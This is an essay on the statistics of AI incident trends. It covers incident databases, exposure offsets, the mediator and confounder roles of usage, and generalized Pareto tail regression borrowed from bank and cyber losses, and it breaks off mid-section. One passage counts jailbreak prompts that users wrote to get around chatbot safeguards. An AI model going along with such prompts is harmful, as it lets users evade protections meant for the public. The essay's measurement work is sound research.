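# Separating capability growth from deployment volume and other shared drivers in trends of severe AI harms

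## What a rising count of AI harms leaves open

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system harms someone or comes close to doing so. Several organisations keep public lists of such events, and the lists are growing fast. The AI Incident Database, an open list that dates from 2020, has 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. The annual figure had stayed under 100 until 2022. A second list, which the OECD compiles from the news, had a monthly high of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326.

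Over the same years, AI systems grew more capable, meaning that they could do more on tests, however many people used them. People also used them far more, and journalists and regulators watched them more closely. Any of these changes could raise the count on its own. We therefore cannot tell from the rise whether capability growth causes severe harm, which is the question that matters for decisions about building and releasing stronger systems. Shared drivers are factors that increase alongside capability and themselves raise recorded harm. The largest is probably deployment volume, the amount of use. Statisticians who study bank losses, hurricanes and nuclear accidents have faced versions of this problem, and some of their methods apply here.

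### How incidents enter the databases

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database. Human editors then check whether AI was involved enough to qualify, and they merge several news stories about one event into a single incident. Stanford HAI says this procedure improves the records but slows additions and favours English-language media and conspicuous cases. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) quotes one of the editors, Daniel Atherton, who attributes part of the rise to closer media scrutiny of AI. He adds that journalists cover only some incidents, and that only some of those stories reach the database. *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (Our World in Data, 2025) warns that the counts for past years also keep changing as editors add old cases.

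The OECD relies on software to find AI incidents and hazards in the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. The monitor takes the roughly 1,000 events a day that have an AI-related tag. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred; hazards, where harm could plausibly follow; and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the most common label among an event's articles can replace the label the event first received. The OECD's documentation gives two figures for the number of incidents and hazards found each day, around 10 and about 30.

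The OECD adopted this procedure in November 2024. It had used older machine-learning classifiers until then, and has been relabelling the earlier events. The effect on the series is large. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) uses a copy of the monitor that ran to October 2024 and included hazards, and reports a monthly peak of 844 in early 2024. The current series counts only incidents, and its highest monthly total is 435. The classifier and the definition both changed between the two versions, so the difference need not reflect a change in AI harm.

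Hazards add further noise to the count. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in September 2026. Two of the hazards, both dated 12 September, appear to cover the same news, that the heads of the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly agreed that development should slow down. A warning about future harm also adds to the total, just as a near miss does.

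Neither list grades severity in a way that supports much statistical analysis, so researchers at MIT built the *AI Incident Tracker* on top of the AI Incident Database. It uses a language model to rate each incident in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The categories extend an earlier taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the first version, which had ten categories. A first call to the model summarised the incident and listed the harms. A second call rated their severity from that structured list alone, because the commentary in news reports had misled the model.

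Spot checks suggested that the model's rating differed from a human's by one or two levels for around 20% of incidents. That error rate is a serious problem for studying severe harm because moderate incidents greatly outnumber catastrophic ones. If 1,000 incidents belong below the top level and 20 belong in it, and the model wrongly puts 2% of the 1,000 in the top level, half of the entries there are mistakes. Mylius also doesn't claim that levels are equivalent across categories, so a "4" for financial loss and a "4" for privacy may not be comparable, and the scale leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs. Even so, the number of severe incidents seems to have grown too. In an earlier edition of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, the number of incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024.

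*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists two open questions about counting incidents: whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people. The answers can greatly change the count. Booth cites an estimate that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour, but a database might record the whole episode as one incident.

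### Three factors in one count

A recorded harm requires an opportunity for harm, a harm that follows from it, and someone who notices and reports it. The count is therefore a product:

recorded harms = exposure × harm per exposure × reporting propensity

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. Its most common measure is deployment volume. Harm per exposure is the number of harms divided by exposure. Reporting propensity is the probability that a harm is recorded in the database.

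The annual count in the AI Incident Database rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, so the product of usage, harm per use and reporting grew by about 55%. The two totals are equally consistent with different changes in each factor. If usage doubled and reporting stayed the same, harm per use fell by 22%. If usage and reporting each grew by a quarter, harm per use hardly changed. If neither changed, harm per use rose by 55%.

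To estimate the factors from data, a statistician would usually write the product as a regression for counts. Let R be the recorded harms in a period, E the exposure, C a capability score and M some measure of media attention. The simplest version treats R as a Poisson variable, the standard distribution for counts of independent events, and sets

log(expected R) = log E + α + βC + γM

The term log E is the offset. The analyst fixes its coefficient at 1 instead of estimating it, which makes the expected count proportional to exposure. The constant α sets the baseline rate. To the extent that M captures reporting, each additional point of capability multiplies harm per unit of exposure by e^β. Incidents tend to cluster, so a negative binomial distribution, which allows more scatter than the Poisson, will often fit better, and the offset works the same way there. An analyst who doubts that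 the count is proportional to exposure can estimate the coefficient on log E instead. A value below 1 would mean that harm grows more slowly than use.

A small invented example shows how much the offset matters. Suppose that a chatbot's capability score goes up by one point between two years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 400 million |
| Harms per million conversations | 2 | 1 |
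| Harms | 200 | 400 |
| Share that reaches the database | 50% | 50% |
| Recorded harms | 100 | 200 |

If the recorded count rises from 100 to 200 while conversations quadruple and capability rises by one point, a regression of the count on capability gives e^β = 2, so the extra point appears to double harm. With an offset for the number of conversations, the ratio becomes (200/400)/(100/100), so e^β = 0.5 and the same point appears to halve harm per conversation. Changes in reporting can produce the same reversal. If conversations had only doubled, but the share of harms reaching the database had also doubled, the recorded count would still have doubled while harm per conversation halved, and the true number of harms would not have changed.

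The rise in the table's raw count is real. Twice as many people were harmed in the second year, which doubles the work of treating or compensating them.

### The missing denominator

All of this requires a figure for E, which nobody has for most AI systems. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. He writes that if reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled.

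Santoro treats driverless cars as an exception because companies and regulators can count both crashes and miles. Deepfakes, synthetic images or recordings that imitate real people, are much harder to count because no registry of generated media exists, and it isn't obvious whether to count the files, the people who see them, or the occasions on which they could deceive someone. For hiring software, adoption figures don't measure use. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies have applicant tracking systems, but the number of hiring decisions that AI shapes remains unknown.

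Even where a denominator could be measured, the choice of denominator can determine whether the rate of harm appears to change. For hospitals, Santoro considers model outputs, clinical decisions that a model informs, and patient encounters in which any AI system is active. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs that no clinician looks at. If a hospital installs more background software and outputs per stay rise from 50 to 200, while the numbers of stays and patients harmed remain the same, harm per output falls by three-quarters but harm per encounter does not change. Santoro adds that even a perfectly accurate rate of adverse outcomes per AI-assisted decision would not show that AI caused them. Showing that would require a comparison with unassisted care.

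The OECD's monitor allows AI incidents to be compared with the total number of AI-related events in the news. The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends*, a conference presentation from January 2026, reports that incidents rose in absolute number while their rate relative to all AI events stayed stable. The monitor's website makes the stronger claim that incidents are falling as a share of AI news. Either result weakens the claim that harm is growing faster than AI activity as a whole. However, news volume measures attention, and only indirectly use. A year full of product launches and stock-market stories lowers the share of incidents without making any system safer, so this ratio is better understood as a rough correction for how likely incidents are to be reported than as a measure of harm per exposure.

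Survey data do not depend on press coverage. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked organisations outside China about their own AI incidents, and 8% reported any in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Incidents had apparently stopped spreading to more organisations but become more frequent in the affected ones. More intensive use of AI could explain this, but so could worse systems or more alert staff, and the survey reports no usage figures that could tell these apart. Firms do miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents.

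### Two effects of capability

Even with good usage data, holding usage fixed and attributing the remaining change in harms to capability addresses only how capability affects harm at a given level of usage. It doesn't show how much harm capability adds by increasing usage.

Capability affects harm directly, because a system's abilities change what happens each time someone uses it. It also increases usage, since people adopt tools that work, and usage in turn affects the amount of harm. Usage has other causes too, such as price cuts or a button that a phone maker adds to every handset. Recorded harm depends both on how much harm occurs and on how much of it gets recorded, which is affected by public attention. Capability and usage both increase that attention.

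If usage and capability rose together only because investment pays for both research and marketing, usage would be a confounder, a variable that creates a misleading association between capability and harm. Holding it fixed would then be the right correction. Earlier usage can also be a confounder, because revenue from customers funds the next model. But capability also attracts users. To that extent, usage is a mediator, a step on the path from capability to harm, and holding it fixed removes part of capability's effect on harm.

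In the notation above, write the effect of capability on usage as

log E = κ + θC + other causes

where κ is again a constant. At fixed usage, an extra point of capability changes the log of harm by β. When usage is free to respond, the change is β + θ, the total effect. In the chatbot example e^β was 0.5. If the capability gain was the whole reason why conversations quadrupled, its total effect was 4 × 0.5 = 2, a doubling of harm. If conversations would have doubled anyway because the price fell, capability accounts for the other doubling, and the total effect was 2 × 0.5 = 1, no change. If they would have quadrupled regardless, the gain halved the number of people harmed. The table is the same in all three cases. Choosing among them requires knowledge of why usage grew, which neither the incident count nor the usage count contains.

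A government estimating how many more victims there would be if developers released stronger systems needs the total effect, including any change in adoption. An insurer that prices cover by the mile or by the query needs the effect at fixed usage, as does a regulator checking whether a product has become safer for the person using it. Some public disagreement about whether AI is becoming more dangerous may come from people having different quantities in mind.

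Estimates of the effect at fixed usage can also mislead. Suppose two chatbots have equal numbers of conversations, but one is more capable. The weaker one must owe its popularity to something besides capability, perhaps heavy marketing to teenagers. If teenagers come to harm more often per conversation, the weaker chatbot will look worse for a reason unrelated to its capability. The comparison is sound only if the analyst has measured whatever drives both usage and harm. Fixed usage is also hard to define when capability changes what people use a system for, since a conversation about recipes and an hour of unsupervised work on a company's servers are hardly the same unit of exposure.

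### Fewer errors, greater reach

The sign of β is uncertain because greater capability can either lower or raise harm per use. A better system makes fewer mistakes, but it can do more damage when something goes wrong or when its user means harm. Booth contrasts a driverless car that fails to detect a cyclist, a harm that comes from a limit of the technology, with deepfakes, whose growth coincided with rapid improvements in quality and accessibility. The two effects may also appear in different statistics. If errors per use fall by half but each error affects ten times as many people, incidents per use halve while the number of people harmed per use rises fivefold. A count regression captures the drop in incidents but misses the rise in people harmed, which calls for a model of the sizes of losses, such as the generalized Pareto distribution for extreme events.

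The MIT tracker offers some evidence on how the mix of incidents has changed. MIT reports that the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share caused intentionally and the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. Booth writes that reports in the tracker of malicious actors using AI have grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025.

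This is what we would expect to see if more capable systems made fewer mistakes and were more useful to criminals. But the inference is weaker than it looks, because the figures are shares of a growing total. The total rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025, so the number of incidents from lack of capability would have fallen only if their share fell by more than a third. A surge in deepfake scams would lower every other category's share even if no other kind of failure became rarer, and cheap access to image generators could cause such a surge without any further improvement in quality. The labels also come from a language model that infers causes from press reports, and MIT calls the patterns indicative and in need of further analysis. Still, the finding makes it harder to argue that greater capability affects all AI harms in the same way. Estimating how much it reduces mistakes or helps criminals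 would require rates for each category.

### Projecting from the calendar

Forecasts of AI incidents have tended to extrapolate from past counts without making these distinctions. Cebrian and colleagues applied exponential smoothing to the OECD series from January 2018, when it averaged about 20 events a month, to October 2024. This method forecasts from an average of past values that gives progressively less weight to older ones, usually with a trend updated in the same way. They present three scenarios for 2030: more than 2,500 incidents and hazards a month with unchecked adoption, around 1,000 with moderate growth, and a decline below current levels under strong regulation.

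The scenarios are named after adoption and regulation, but exponential smoothing uses only past counts as input, not measurements of either. The projection therefore can't show what would happen if usage doubled while safeguards stayed the same, or the reverse. It is also hard to check against later data because the OECD has changed its classifier and the January 2026 figure of 435 excludes hazards.

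The same paper describes a change whose cause is clearer. It tracks more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts, which users write to get around a chatbot's safeguards, collected between December 2022 and December 2023. In June 2023 OpenAI updated ChatGPT in a way that made such prompts harder to use, and their number fell below the earlier trend. A curve fitted to the data through May would have missed this change. A model with a term for safeguards could have represented it, but one update to one product provides little evidence for estimating the size of that term.

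Poisson regression on the calendar year is another way to extend the curve, and it can include a break that lets growth speed up after a chosen date. With the break at 2021 the model is

log(expected R) = a + b × year + c × (years since 2021, or zero before then)

After 2021 the count grows at the rate b + c. By the decomposition, this rate is the sum of the growth rates of exposure, harm per exposure, and reporting propensity. The regression estimates the sum but cannot separate its three parts. It also does not identify the cause of a break. A break at 2021 falls soon after the AI Incident Database opened and before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so it may reflect the start of systematic collection as much as anything that AI systems did.

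Not knowing what drives the growth matters more in longer forecasts. If the 55% growth of 2025 continued for five more years, the database would record about 3,300 incidents in 2030, nine times the 2025 figure. If the growth comes mostly from new users, it will slow once most people who want AI tools have them. If it comes from press attention, it could stop within a year if editors lose interest, even with no change in the number of people harmed. If harm per use is rising with capability, growth may continue long after adoption has levelled off. A trend line gives the same 3,300 in each case, and its error band reflects only the scatter of past counts, not the uncertainty about the cause of the growth. A regression that replaces the year with measured usage, capability and press attention would allow a different forecast for each case, provided that the three have not risen too closely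 together for their effects to be separated.

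## Bank losses: tail models with explanatory variables

A count of incidents gives a small billing error the same weight as a ruinous fraud. Banks have to distinguish the two because regulators require them to hold capital against operational losses, which come from fraud, mistakes, lawsuits, failed systems and outside events rather than from bad loans or falling markets. Under one approach of the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, the capital had to cover a total that losses would exceed in only one year in a thousand. Because no bank has a thousand years of records, statisticians have to estimate that total by modelling how often large losses occur, how large they get, and how both change with conditions.

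The Italian bank UniCredit recorded 40,871 operational losses above €2,000 between January 2005 and mid-2014. Hambuckers, Groll and Kneib (2018), in *Understanding the Economic Determinants of the Severity of Operational Losses*, report that the mean loss was about eight times the median and nearly three times the 75th percentile. A few losses make up much of the total, so a regression on the average loss would depend mostly on those few.

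### Losses above a threshold

Analysts therefore set a high threshold, u, and study only the losses above it. For each exceedance they record the excess, y, which is the amount by which the loss passes the threshold. Under the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD), the probability that an excess is larger than y is

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale, σ, has the same units as the losses, and doubling it doubles every quantile of the excess, including the median. The shape, ξ, has no units and determines how slowly the probability declines at large sizes. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ), and when ξ is negative, the losses have an upper limit. Positive values give a heavy tail. The variance is infinite when ξ is 0.5 or above, and the mean is also infinite when ξ is 1 or above, so the average of a growing sample does not converge.

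| Size of excess | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than σ | 37% | 44% | 50% |
| More than 10σ | 0.005% | 2.8% | 9.1% |
| More than 100σ | practically never | 0.04% | 1.0% |

Changing ξ from 0 to 1 hardly affects the number of excesses above σ, but it makes those above 10σ about 2,000 times as common. Most of the data are therefore of little use for estimating ξ, and the estimate depends on the rare large losses.

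The justification for the GPD is a limit theorem that Balkema and de Haan published in 1974 and Pickands in 1975. For a very wide range of distributions, the excesses over a threshold approach a GPD as the threshold rises, much as averages approach a normal distribution. The heavy-tailed case is easy to derive. Suppose that, among large losses, the probability of exceeding x falls in proportion to x^(−1/ξ). Doubling x then always divides the probability by the same factor, 2^(1/ξ). Given that a loss is above u, the probability that it is above u + y is

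((u + y)/u)^(−1/ξ) = (1 + y/u)^(−1/ξ)

This is a GPD with σ = ξu. Real losses need not follow a power law exactly. Their tail may differ from a power law by a factor that varies slowly with size and matters less as the threshold rises, as Schneider, Krajina and Krivobokova (2019) explain in *Threshold Selection in Univariate Extreme Value Analysis*.

### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold leaves many exceedances, but the theorem's approximation may be poor, which would bias the estimates. Raising the threshold leaves fewer exceedances and makes the estimates erratic. Many analysts plot the estimate of ξ against the threshold and look for a flat stretch, but different people will see it in different places. Others use the largest 10% of the data, or the √n largest of n observations. Schneider and colleagues consider these rules neither theoretically justified nor driven by the data, and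 propose two automatic methods that require no settings from the analyst.

A higher threshold leaves fewer losses from which to estimate ξ, so the estimate is less precise. The Hill estimator, a popular estimator of ξ, averages log(loss/threshold) over the k largest losses. Ignoring bias, its standard error is about ξ/√k, or 0.08 with ξ = 0.8 and 100 exceedances. Fitting a GPD also requires estimating σ, which raises the standard error of ξ to about (1 + ξ)/√k, or 0.18. With that error, 100 exceedances can barely distinguish a shape of 0.6 from one of 0.9, which is discouraging for AI data, where severe incidents are few.

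Explanatory variables complicate the choice of threshold, because a loss that is extreme under some conditions may be ordinary under others. In the UniCredit data, a quarter of the losses from damage to physical assets exceeded about €5,800, while a quarter of those from fraud by the bank's own staff exceeded about €53,000. (The bank multiplied all losses by an undisclosed factor, so only their relative sizes are meaningful.) Hambuckers and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each of seven types of loss, so that a quarter of the losses of each type exceeded it. This left 10,217 losses above the thresholds.

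*Constant versus Covariate Dependent Threshold in the Peaks-Over Threshold Method* (Minkah and de Wet, 2018) compares one fixed threshold with two that vary with a covariate, using simulated data whose tail becomes lighter as the covariate increases. The fixed threshold generally gave the best estimates where the true ξ was 0.5 or 0.3. It did badly where ξ was 0.13, because few observations were large enough to exceed it. Minkah and de Wet conclude that no method is best everywhere.

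A moving threshold also changes what the rate of exceedances means. If an analyst sets the threshold each year at the level that a quarter of that year's losses exceed, the proportion above it is always a quarter, and any general growth in the size of losses raises the threshold instead. A threshold that stays fixed over time, as Hambuckers and colleagues used within each type of loss, is safer for judging whether severe harm is becoming more common.

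### Records grow with volume

We should expect the largest loss to grow as the amount of business grows, even if nothing else changes. A large new loss may therefore reflect only more business, though people often take it as a sign that a risk has changed.

Let n be the number of independent exceedances, each with probability (x/u)^(−1/ξ) of being above x. The largest is below some value m only if all n are below it, which has probability

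[1 − (m/u)^(−1/ξ)]^n

Setting this equal to one half gives the median record. For large n the solution is

m ≈ u × (n/ln 2)^ξ

so the median record grows as n to the power ξ. Ten times the volume multiplies it by 10^ξ, which is about 3.2 if ξ = 0.5 and 10 if ξ = 1. With a threshold of $1 million and ξ = 0.5, the median record is about $12 million among 100 exceedances and $38 million among 1,000. With ξ = 1 the figures are $144 million and $1.4 billion. In a thin tail, with ξ = 0, a tenfold increase in volume only adds about 2.3σ to the record.

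If there are 100 exceedances in one year and 1,000 in the next, all from the same distribution, each of the 1,100 is equally likely to be the largest. The chance of a new record in the second year is therefore 91%, whatever the value of ξ.

The size of a record loss is weak evidence too, because it varies so much. For ξ = 0.5, the middle 90% of record losses fall between about half the median and 3.7 times the median. For ξ = 1, they fall between about a quarter of the median and 13.5 times the median. An AI loss ten times as large as any before it would be unsurprising if usage had grown tenfold and ξ were near 1.

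The average loss can mislead in the same way. It approaches a fixed value as exceedances accumulate if ξ is below 1, but if ξ is above 1, a typical average keeps growing, roughly as n to the power ξ − 1, where n is the number of exceedances. With ξ = 1.2, ten times the volume raises it by about 60%, even though the distribution of losses hasn't changed. Dividing total losses by the number of incidents then removes only part of the effect of volume.

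### What volume can and cannot change

The better approach is to model the number of exceedances and their sizes separately. In *Statistics of extreme ocean environments*, Jones, Randell and colleagues (2018) estimate the frequency of large storm waves separately from their height, because both vary with wave direction but do not necessarily vary together.

If each opportunity for harm, such as a payment or a conversation, has a small probability of causing a loss above u, then doubling the number of similar, independent opportunities doubles the expected rate of such losses. Their sizes still follow the same distribution, so σ and ξ do not change. Therefore, if a capability score is associated with a change in σ or ξ, growth in the number of such opportunities cannot explain the association. We can conclude this even without a measure of usage.

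This argument fails in two situations. The first is when people start to use a system for higher-stakes work. An AI assistant that used to draft emails might begin to make payments, so each mistake can cost more even if the number of sessions stays the same. Capability growth makes this quite likely, since people presumably delegate more valuable work to systems that perform well. Capability would then increase losses indirectly, by changing how people use the system.

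The argument also fails if one fault strikes many users at once, because the uses are then not independent and the harm from a fault depends on how many people share the system. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for such events. They found over 150 with at least two victims, connected to more than 5,000 claims. One of the largest involved a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, and another involved the file-transfer program MOVEit.

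The study measured the size of an event by the number of organisations that claimed, and corrected for exposure by giving each claim less weight in years with more total claims. The sizes were consistent with a power law in which the probability fell by a factor of five to seven for each tenfold increase in size. If this is the probability of exceeding a given size, as the study's estimates of return periods imply, ξ is between about 1.2 and 1.4. The mean would then be infinite, though the number of organisations in the world limits how large an event can be. Insurers' claims also exclude uninsured victims. Still, the study supports the view that shared software can produce a very heavy tail even if no single victim suffers an unusual loss.

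Conversely, an unchanged σ and ξ would not show that losses had stayed the same size. Suppose each fault now reaches k times as many people, and every loss becomes k times as large. If the tail follows a power law exactly, the number of losses above a fixed threshold u rises by a factor of k^(1/ξ), but the sizes of those losses have the same distribution as before, because the formula for the excess contains only u and ξ. With ξ = 1, doubling every loss has the same effect on the exceedances as doubling the number of independent uses. To tell these cases apart, an analyst would need to count the small faults as well, or record how many people each fault affected.

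Multiplying every loss by a constant does not change the shape parameter ξ. A covariate effect on the shape is therefore harder to explain by wider reach than an effect on the scale, and claims that AI losses have thickening tails are, strictly, claims about the shape. A change in the mix of activities could still affect the shape, and so could a change in reporting if small losses used to go unreported more often than large ones. Better reporting would then add mostly small exceedances and make the tail look lighter. UniCredit's threshold for external fraud was about €10,600, well above the €2,000 at which its records begin, which probably reduces this problem, but a database compiled from the news has no such cut-off.

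### The regression and its likelihood

Davison and Smith (1990), in *Models for exceedances over high thresholds*, developed the method that most later work follows. The analyst lets the parameters of the GPD depend on explanatory variables, as the expected value does in ordinary regression. With a model for the rate, and a single covariate x, this gives three equations:

log λ = log E + a₀ + a₁x

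log σ = b₀ + b₁x

log ξ = c₀ + c₁x

Here λ is the expected number of exceedances in a period, and log E is the offset for exposure. The logarithms keep λ, the scale and the shape ξ positive. Assuming a positive shape rules out thin and bounded tails, and an analyst who wants to allow for them can model ξ itself instead of its logarithm. If x is a capability score, one extra point multiplies the rate per unit of exposure by e^(a₁), the scale by e^(b₁) and the shape by e^(c₁).

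Maximum likelihood chooses the coefficients that make the observed data most probable. Let N be the number of exceedances in period t, and y the size of each excess i. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood is

ℓ = Σₜ (N log λ − λ) − Σᵢ [log σ + (1 + 1/ξ) log(1 + ξy/σ)]

where λ takes its value for the period, and σ and ξ take theirs for the individual loss. The first sum is the Poisson likelihood of the counts and contains only the a coefficients. The second is the GPD likelihood of the sizes and contains only b and c. An analyst can therefore fit them separately, and an error in the usage figures that enters only through log E does not affect the estimates of b₁ and c₁.

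To test whether x affects the shape, analysts fit the model twice, once with c₁ fixed at 0 and once with it free. If c₁ is 0, twice the difference in log-likelihood approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With many candidate models, analysts more often compare information criteria, which penalise extra coefficients. The AIC adds 2 to −2ℓ for each coefficient, and the BIC adds the logarithm of the sample size for each coefficient, about 9.2 for the UniCredit exceedances. Lower values are better. Analysts can also fit each model to part of the data and check how well it predicts the rest.

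Chavez-Demoulin, Embrechts and Hofert (2016), in *An extreme value approach for modeling Operational Risk losses depending on covariates*, applied a flexible tail model to bank losses. Both the Poisson rate and the severity distribution depended on covariates through smooth curves instead of straight lines, and the fitting procedure penalised curves that bent too much. Hambuckers and colleagues point out that the only covariates were time and the type of loss. The model can therefore show that a tail has become heavier over the years, but it can't separate the effects of the drivers that changed over that period. A regression of AI incident counts on the year has the same limitation.

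A covariate that describes the firm is more informative. *Modeling operational risk depending on covariates* (Embrechts, Mizgier and Chen, 2018) used weaknesses in firms' internal controls as covariates, with loss data from several industries. Firms with more of certain weaknesses also had more severe losses. Control weaknesses are probably the closest parallel in the banking literature to a capability score, because they concern the quality of an organisation's systems and not the amount of business that passes through them. However, firms with weak controls may also differ in what business they do.

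### UniCredit's losses and the economy

Hambuckers and colleagues replaced calendar time with 20 economic indicators, including unemployment, economic growth, house prices, the VIX (a measure of expected stock-market volatility), the bank's leverage (its assets relative to its equity) and the growth of its deposits. They used each indicator's value from the previous quarter, partly to reduce the risk that losses were influencing the indicator. They also let each indicator's effect differ between the seven types of loss. The model had 294 coefficients, 147 for the scale and 147 for the shape.

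Ordinary significance tests were a poor way to choose variables here. By those tests, 282 of the 294 coefficients were significant, but the resulting model predicted held-out quarters much worse than one without any economic variables. The paper instead used the LASSO, which subtracts from the likelihood a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the coefficients, forcing weak ones to zero. It set the strength of the penalty with a version of the BIC, then re-estimated the remaining coefficients without the penalty.

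Only seven economic terms remained in the model. Higher unemployment in Italy was associated with a lighter tail, with an increase of one standard deviation lowering ξ by about 10%. The same increase in the VIX raised ξ by about 4%. The scale increased with economic growth, most clearly for losses involving clients and products, and with house prices for losses from employment disputes. The paper's explanation is that transactions and legal settlements both get larger in good times.

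Deposit growth is the explanatory variable that comes closest to measuring the volume of business. Faster deposit growth raised the rate of losses. If more deposits meant only more independent opportunities for loss, it would have left the size distribution unchanged, but for external fraud, which includes hacking and credit-card fraud, it also raised ξ. Hambuckers and colleagues suggest that larger flows of money allow larger thefts, which is a case of higher stakes.

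They calculated the parameters under three economic scenarios. Deposits shrink by 15% in the crisis, and grow by 5% in the moderate scenario and by 20% in the expansion.

| | Crisis | Moderate | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| External fraud: exceedances per quarter | 12.8 | 30.4 | 45.8 |
| External fraud: scale σ (thousands) | 15.2 | 17.4 | 18.4 |
| External fraud: shape ξ | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
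| Internal fraud: exceedances per quarter | 2.3 | 6.1 | 10.1 |
| Internal fraud: scale σ (thousands) | 80.9 | 93.1 | 98.0 |
| Internal fraud: shape ξ | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

From crisis to expansion, ξ rises by more than 40% for external fraud but falls slightly for internal fraud. Deposit growth accounts for the whole difference, since it is the only variable whose effect on ξ is specific to one type of loss. Under the GPD formula, the 99th-percentile excess for external fraud is about twice as large in the expansion as in the crisis, while for internal fraud it is only about 9% larger.

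Overall risk depends on more than the shape parameter ξ. Financial turmoil raises ξ for most types of loss, but the capital required under the model is about three times as high in the expansion as in the crisis, mainly because large losses are much more frequent then and their scale, σ, is larger. Estimates of σ and ξ also tend to err in opposite directions, which is why Jones and colleagues work with a transformed pair of parameters. Judging an effect by how it changes a high quantile is therefore safer than judging it by either coefficient alone.

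Leaving out the economic variables makes the tail look heavier. In a model with only the type of loss, ξ is constant and above 1 for internal fraud, errors in executing transactions and damage to physical assets, which implies an infinite mean. When the economic variables are included, ξ is above 1 only during crises. A single estimate of ξ for a whole period may therefore largely reflect a few turbulent quarters.

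The evidence for the seven terms is mixed. Adding them to the model with only the type of loss raises the log-likelihood by 30.3. Twice that is 60.6, well above the 5% critical value of 14.1 for seven degrees of freedom, but this test overstates the evidence because the terms were selected using the same data. The AIC favours the larger model by 47 points, while the ordinary BIC favours the smaller one by 4. In predicting held-out quarters, the larger model gains 12 units of log-likelihood over more than 10,000 losses, which is a small improvement.

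More seriously, the economic variables change only once a quarter, and the data cover 38 quarters. Thousands of losses share the same unemployment rate, so the effective sample for estimating the effect of unemployment is much smaller than the number of losses. Hambuckers and colleagues demonstrated the danger by adding five series of random numbers to an unpenalised model and repeating this 500 times. At least one of the random series was significant in 67% of the repetitions.

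Variables with persistent trends, such as capability and usage, cause even more trouble. In simulations where the irrelevant covariates wandered over time, significance tests selected 71% of them, and the LASSO about 1%. But when the relevant covariates wandered too, the LASSO detected 94% of the true effects on the scale and only 38% of those on the shape. If an analyst uses this method on AI losses and finds that capability has no effect on the shape parameter ξ, that is only weak evidence that there is no effect.

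Two of the UniCredit results also call for caution. First, the tail was lighter after quarters with high leverage, although high leverage usually means more risk. Hambuckers and colleagues suggest that the bank tended to reduce its leverage after it had been high. This may be right, but they arrived at the explanation after seeing the result. Second, when they raised the threshold so that only a tenth of losses exceeded it, the deposit effect on external fraud moved from the shape parameter to the scale parameter. The finding that deposits affect the size of external frauds is therefore more robust than the finding that they affect the shape of the tail. All these results come from one bank, but the loss data have been released, so others can check them.

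### Cyber losses

Cyber losses are closer to AI harms than bank losses are. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2024) applies the same type of model to them, using Advisen's commercial database of companies' dollar losses in the United States and elsewhere. It lets both parameters of the GPD depend on characteristics of the company and the event, including the category of cyber risk, and compares several official and commercial classifications of cyber risk.

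Malavasi and colleagues judged each classification by its forecasts. They fitted the model to five years of data, predicted the sizes of the next year's losses, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. Severity forecasts that used the categories were often statistically indistinguishable from forecasts that used random categories or none. The categories did appear useful for forecasting the number of events. The researchers recommend that insurers use one severity model for all types of cyber event and let only the frequency vary by type.

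Earlier studies had found significant differences in severity between types of cyber event. The forecasts suggest that many such differences don't last long enough to be useful, perhaps because attackers and defences change quickly. A test on new data is therefore more convincing than a significant coefficient, and the same would be true of a capability effect. The negative result is also limited, because in simulations the tests often failed to detect real differences, particularly in small samples. It is reasonable to conclude that the categories are poor predictors of severity in this database, but not that all types of cyber event have the same tail.

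### When frequency and severity rise together

The likelihood separates into one part for the rate of losses and another for their sizes only if the model includes whatever affects both. A driver left out of the model can make losses more frequent and more severe in the same periods. *Bayesian Extreme Value Theory with Hawkes-AR-Gumbel Dependence for Extreme CVaR Estimation* (Ballesteros Gómez, Garrido-Merchán and Pérez-Velasco, 2026) examines what happens when banks ignore this possibility.

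The simplest of their models with a hidden driver gives each year an unobserved level of stress, Z, which appears in two equations:

log λ = a₀ + pZ

log σ = b₀ + qZ

If p and q are both positive, a bad year has more large losses, and each tends to be larger. A model that assumes the number and size of losses are independent underestimates how often many losses and large ones occur in the same year.

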